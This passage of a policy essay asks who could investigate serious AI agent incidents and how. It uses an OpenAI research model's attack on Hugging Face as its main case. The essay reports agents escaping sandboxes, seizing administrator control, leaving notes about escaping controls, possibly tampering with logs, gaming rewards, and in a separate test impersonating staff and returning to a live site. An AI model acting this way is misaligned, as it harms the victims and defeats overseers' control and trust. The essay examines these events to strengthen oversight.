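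Experts without ties to AI companies are hard to find. One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which should help the office, but another has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. An investigation team would need strict recusal rules and enough staff to keep working when some members are recused.

California's lawmakers are more interested in prevention. On December 7 they introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An amendment creating an investigator would fit well in this package. The July FRONTIER Act could have interfered with such an amendment, because it would have stopped states from making their own rules on incident reporting, but the three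 newest federal proposals would not interfere.

### Europe, Britain and Australia

The European Commission has the strongest powers of any body now looking at the incidents. It can demand documents, and under the AI Act it can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to give them access. The Commission's experts might therefore be able to insist on running the research model, which METR could not do, if OpenAI still has the model and the Act covers the case.

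In its decision, the Commission could explain the cause of an incident, but only as far as needed to establish a violation. A European case might therefore give the public a lot of information about OpenAI's risk assessments but little about why hundreds of agents joined an attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute is far better funded than CAISSI, but it cannot compel a company to cooperate. A British minister can set up an inquiry with that power under the Inquiries Act 2005. Such an inquiry would struggle to enforce its orders against OpenAI in California. It could investigate the institute's own two incidents much more easily, since the agents were running in British government tests and the institute presumably holds the transcripts.

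Nobody appears to have proposed such an inquiry, but there are good reasons to hold one. The behaviour was serious, and the two agents ran on models from different developers, which would allow some comparison. The inquiry could take sworn evidence and publish its findings without a company's permission. Its main weakness would be that a minister would set the terms for an investigation of the government's own institute, so the chairman would need to come from outside.

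Australia could appoint a royal commission, which can also compel evidence, but OpenAI, in the United States, holds most of the evidence about the Medicare breach. The country's AI Safety Institute has the expertise to help and took part in the rapid review. But it was also part of the government's response, so its independence would be in doubt if it investigated that response. The AI safety law planned for 2027 is the better opportunity, because parliament could require the new regulator to publish the causes of serious incidents, or could create a separate investigator.

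### Who could start first

| Candidate | Legal authority | Expertise | Independence | Present capacity | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | None over companies | Strong | Weak | About 30 staff, no permanent head | Yes, to compel evidence |
| NTSB | Strong, but only in transport | Strong on accidents, unproven on AI | Strong | About 400 staff, already busy | Yes |
| CISA | Unclear for agent incidents | Strong on cyberattacks | Partial: it also helps the companies | Unclear | Probably |
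| Cyber Safety Review Board | Advisory | Depends on its members | Partial: government and industry members | No members | Only for subpoenas |
| Select committee | Strong | Would need to hire | Partial: outside the industry, but political | None until a chamber votes | No |
| Presidential commission | Weak over companies | Could recruit widely | Depends on the President | None | Only for subpoenas |
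| California's attorney general | Strong, for violations of law | Unclear | Strong | Already investigating | No |
| European Commission | Strong, if the AI Act applies | Unclear | Strong | Already questioning developers | No |
| British statutory inquiry | Strong within Britain | Could use the AI Security Institute | Partial: a minister sets the terms | None | No |
| Australian royal commission | Strong within Australia | Could use the AI Safety Institute | Partial: the government sets the terms | None | No |

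The European Commission will probably take the next formal step, since it may open cases in December or January. A presidential commission or a revived Cyber Safety Review Board could begin investigating the causes within weeks, but either would need voluntary cooperation from the companies and an administration that wanted to know what happened.

A select committee is the best option for an American investigation that has subpoena power and doesn't require a new law. The new Congress could create one in January that could examine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together. It would have two years before the next election changed its membership, and the Rogers Commission needed four months.

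A permanent American investigator would take much longer to set up. Congress would have to pass a law, fund the new body and let it hire people whom AI companies can pay far more. The timetable might be similar to that of the SAFE AI Act. Even if the new Congress passed that act in its first month, most of its measures would not take effect until the middle of 2028.

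## What would an AI incident investigation need to work?

In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, proposed in the Guardian that Congress create a federal body modelled on the NTSB to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams quotes them as saying that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to examine the Hugging Face attack. The new body could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and hire outside experts such as METR.

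Arnold and Llerena also proposed limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only after a clear trigger and would stay "bound to the incident". The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency would take priority so that companies did not face several investigations of the same event.

Most of these limits are sensible, but the phrase "bound to the incident" needs careful drafting. METR's investigation was also bound to the incident and left out the message boards from May. A statute should let investigators trace causes as far back as they go, including into a model's training.

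The NTSB model also relies on accidents being rare and public and leaving wreckage, as plane crashes do. An agent incident may be one of hundreds and may go unnoticed outside the company, and most of the evidence is on the company's own computers.

### The access METR wants

METR published its own proposal the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR thinks investigators need, only some of which OpenAI provided.

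| What METR wants | What OpenAI provided in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | Nothing: training was out of scope |
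| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Nothing |

Searches of training data matter most for finding a root cause. They could show how often training had rewarded tricks like the clock change that OpenAI reported. Retraining a model without those examples would then test whether they caused the behaviour, though this is probably too expensive to do often.

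There is no agreed method for investigating AI incidents yet. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) noted that a draft EU code of practice asked developers for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but that the processes for producing one remained underdeveloped. An investigative body would have to develop its methods during its first cases.

### What counts as an incident

Voluntary practices published in October by three federal agencies, NIST (the standards institute that houses CAISSI), NSA and CISA, supply some definitions. In their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), "control incident" means essentially the same thing as "agent incident". An event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, but it does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

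A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Under the usual definition, an agent's escape from its sandbox is a near miss if it hurts nobody, but the agencies count it as a full control incident. Their definition suits AI well because reporting doesn't depend on whether the agent happened to damage something valuable.

It also separates control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from ordinary cyberattacks, in which a computer system is the target. Hoefer points out that Anthropic's visa applications fit the new definition, although nobody had hacked the model and it had not broken into anything.

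The ten practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. Developers should keep logs that agents cannot alter, reconstruct what the agents did, look for the root cause, and strengthen containment before restarting. OpenAI's restart on July 7 would have been hard to defend under the containment standard.

But a developer can ignore all ten practices in NIST's playbook, and no agency has promised to investigate what it reports. Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. One practice is to coordinate with affected parties, but victims can't make a developer do this.

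GovAI would put much more of this into law. Its September brief made seven recommendations, here in shortened form:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
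6. Try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
7. Make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The second recommendation is essential. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argued that advanced AI, like nuclear power and aviation, needs mandatory incident rules. But its proposed regime would start only after a company had deployed a model, so it would not have covered OpenAI's research model.

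Countries should also share lessons with each other, as Australia's experience with OpenAI shows. In October, Singapore's prime minister suggested an international pilot for doing so, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

### When incidents are common

In May, METR reported 44 incidents in which agents from the main developers had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reported that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes in which agents had done things nobody asked for. The figures probably differ so much because they count different things. No agency could investigate tens of thousands of episodes, and most of them would not deserve it.

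Outside aviation, the NTSB investigates only "significant events", according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. An AI investigator would need the same kind of mandate, and someone would have to define "significant". The three federal agencies have left severity scores for future work.

Until a scale exists, a short list of events would be a better trigger for a full investigation than a score. An investigation could open when an agent enters or damages someone else's system, takes control of the developer's own infrastructure, or tampers with the record of what it did. The first two are fairly easy to verify. The third belongs on the list because an agent that can falsify its transcript undermines every safeguard that relies on reading that transcript.

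Developers could report incidents below the threshold for investigation in a brief standard form. The investigator should be free to examine a few of these, chosen partly at random, because a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to describe an event as falling just below it. The investigator could also treat fifty similar escapes as one case, to avoid the mistake of NASA's engineers, who looked at foam strikes one at a time and missed the trend.

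A list like this depends on a developer who can see what its agents are doing. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn about models that anyone can download. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a worm, a program that spreads from device to device, and that the worm could change its strategy as it spread. If somebody released a worm like this, there might be no company with the transcripts and no operator willing to come forward. Investigators would have to start from the victims' machines, as the police do, and the accident-board model would be of little help.

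### Keeping the evidence

A developer's logs are easier to lose than a wrecked aircraft because a computer can overwrite them if the developer does nothing. The first known official demand that OpenAI keep its records came on August 4, two weeks after its admission. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reported that 15 state attorneys general wanted all records of the breach, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

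Some evidence was already in doubt by then. According to METR, agents had gained administrator permissions on the cluster that held their message board by July 19, a day before OpenAI copied the board. They could have edited or deleted messages before the copy was made. METR thought this unlikely but could not rule it out. Most of the transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity, and they had no times for individual actions. The researchers had to reconstruct the times and checked their method against 20 that OpenAI had retrieved.

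Developers should therefore preserve evidence before they know anything is wrong. Anyone who runs an agent with little supervision could copy its transcript and instructions to storage the agent can't reach, and keep them for perhaps a year. This would not cost much, since even at ten million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take up about 50 gigabytes, less than most new phones can hold.

The exact version of the model takes more storage and can be dangerous to keep, but deleting it should count as tampering with evidence. Encrypting it, as OpenAI did, is a good way to store it, provided that an investigator can order the company to run it again in a sealed environment.

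When an outside lab runs the test, as in the Gemini case, the lab should keep the transcripts and the developer should keep the model. The government has not settled who should keep what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities as areas for future work.

### Trade secrets and security

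Transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models, and they may contain working instructions for breaking into computers. A government archive of transcripts, or worse, of the models themselves, would be a target for foreign intelligence services.

But much of this risk comes from copying and publishing the material, and an investigator can read it without doing either. Investigators could work on the developer's premises, as METR did, leave the model where it is, and withhold the details of a software flaw until the software's owner has fixed it. The company should be able to argue for a redaction, but the investigator should decide, as the NTSB does.

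Developers already accept some disclosure to their direct rivals. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. How much they share is unclear, and each company presumably chooses what to offer. Even so, it is hard to argue that a company can share a secret with a competitor but not with a federal investigator who would break the law by leaking it.

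### Candour and liability

OpenAI published its report on August 26. Around the same time, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. California sued OpenAI in November. The state says the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

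These cases may be entirely justified, but they give the next company another reason to write down less.

The law should protect explanations but not the underlying evidence, as Moran's bill would do for incident reports. The protection should also cover what engineers tell investigators. A company that reported late or lied would lose the protection, and no company could fire an employee for answering an investigator's questions.

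GovAI is right to suggest a pilot programme, because nobody knows how much more candid companies would be if their accounts were protected. Airlines and their pilots responded well to a similar offer, but most railway companies ignored theirs. The protection would also disadvantage victims, who could not use a company's frankest account of what it did to them.

### Investigators who need an invitation

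METR's researchers admitted that wanting to be invited back had affected how they wrote their report. A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the terms of the investigation. The commenter wrote that if companies would not volunteer the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has, the law should require both for incidents above a certain severity.

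A legal right of entry, public funding and control over the final text would together solve most of this problem. METR could still do much of the technical work as the agency's contractor, as Arnold and Llerena suggest.

Hiring from METR would not make the agency fully independent, because METR has run pilot projects with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon and would still want to work with them after the investigation. The agency should therefore write the conclusions itself, and would be wise to hire from more than one outside group.

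### More text than people can read

METR's 1,300 transcripts would run to about a billion words if each were a million tokens long, and many are longer. One person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them, so any investigator of a large agent incident will have to use AI to read the evidence.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, for analysis, and by the last visit OpenAI was allowing up to 400 million tokens a minute. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors.

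A public investigator could do better by running models on its own computers, as Hugging Face did when it studied the attack. It could give the same transcripts to models from two developers and look into where the models disagree. It could also plant known examples of deception among the records and count how many the models find.

People would still have to check samples by hand. If they read 300 randomly chosen passages that the AI had passed as harmless and found no problems, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of such passages contained one. METR checked the completeness of its final set of transcripts in a similar way, with a sample of 100 messages. A sample of this size could still miss a rare but important lie, so investigators should read the main organisers' transcripts much more closely.

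### The Hugging Face dates under an NTSB-style rule

If a rule like the NTSB's had covered AI developers in the spring of 2026, a developer would have had to preserve the evidence as soon as it learned of an incident and notify the investigator within a day. Investigators would have arrived within three days and published the basic facts within 30. The dates would have depended on which event the deadlines were counted from.

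| Step | What happened | If the clock starts when OpenAI learns of the attack (July 20) | If it starts when OpenAI finds its internal service compromised (July 5) | If it starts when staff see agents on the internet (about May 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to preserve evidence | August 4, by demand of 15 states | July 20 | July 5 | May 26 |
| Notice | July 21, to the public | July 21 | July 6 | May 27 |
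| Outside investigators arrive | July 29, by invitation | July 23 | July 8 | May 29 |
| First detailed public account | August 26 | August 19 | August 4 | June 25 |

If the rule counts only harm to outsiders, investigators arrive only six days earlier, when the attack is already over, and the public gets an account only a week earlier. But the investigators can demand the complete transcripts at once, and nobody can redact their conclusions.

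If the clock had started on July 5, investigators would have arrived on the day the agents set up their new message board, two days before one of them found the Hugging Face credentials. The July 5 event should have been hard to overlook, because someone had taken administrator-level control of a company system. But an accident investigator could not have stopped OpenAI from restarting its tests on July 7, just as the NTSB can't ground an aircraft and leaves that to the FAA. Another authority would have needed the power to delay the restart.

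In theory, a clock starting in May would have given six weeks' warning. An investigator would probably have opened a file and told OpenAI to keep the records, rather than send anyone to look at agents that were leaving each other notes. When the monitor raised its alert on June 27, someone outside the company with no deadline to meet would have received a second report of the same behaviour and could have asked why it was still going on.

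All of this assumes that OpenAI would have recognised what it was seeing, but its leaders were slow to hear of the warning signs. A duty to report should therefore begin when anyone responsible for monitoring agents learns of an incident, and those people need a simple test for what to report. The clear criteria and regular drills recommended in the federal practices would help.

Hugging Face, as the target, could also have triggered an investigation. It cut the agents off on July 13 and later counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, but it did not know whose agents they were. An investigator could have sent the pattern of activity to every large developer and ordered each to search its logs. OpenAI might then have identified the agents as its own several days before July 20, without needing them to attack it first.

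### Would engineers, courts or insurers do better?

Much of the federal advice on preparation is ordinary security engineering, such as limiting agents' access to other systems and to the internet. OpenAI could have prevented a lot with these measures, and a government with money for only one thing should probably spend it on getting companies to adopt them.

But engineers also need to know which of their assumptions failed. The practices tell them to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. Most older security rules were written without that assumption. Anthropic and Microsoft both said in March filings to NIST that existing federal incident definitions don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Security teams are used to looking for an intruder, but in these cases the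 company had started the agent itself.

Unlike an accident investigator, a court can award damages and forbid a company to do something again. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the September lawsuit's central claim: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." If California proves its figure of more than 80 losses of control, it will also have answered whether the attack was part of a pattern, a question that METR's terms excluded.

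A lawsuit could take years, and a settlement might keep the evidence private. Other developers need to know what went wrong by their next training run. A separate investigation can go ahead alongside the lawsuit, since plane crashes regularly lead to both an NTSB report and a lawsuit.

The case for insurers comes from history. Neely notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (2026) that insurers funded Lloyd's Register, which judged the safety of ships for decades before governments did. Fire insurers likewise paid for Underwriters Laboratories, which has tested electrical devices since 1894.

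Neely thinks AI is following the same path. In October, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents attacked the live website of Epoch AI, a research group, and impersonated its staff. When Trajectory moved them to a copy of the site, they worked out that it was a copy and twice went back to the real one. Both organisations published frank accounts, and Epoch proposed standards under which testers would get consent before a test, monitor it, and report fully afterwards. No law required any of this. Neely believes each organisation was open because it knew the other would publish.

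That pressure works only when the victim notices the attack and can identify the attacker. Australia's Medicare agency had done neither until OpenAI emailed it almost three months after the attack. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for AI agents, so insurers would be among the most interested readers of an investigator's reports.
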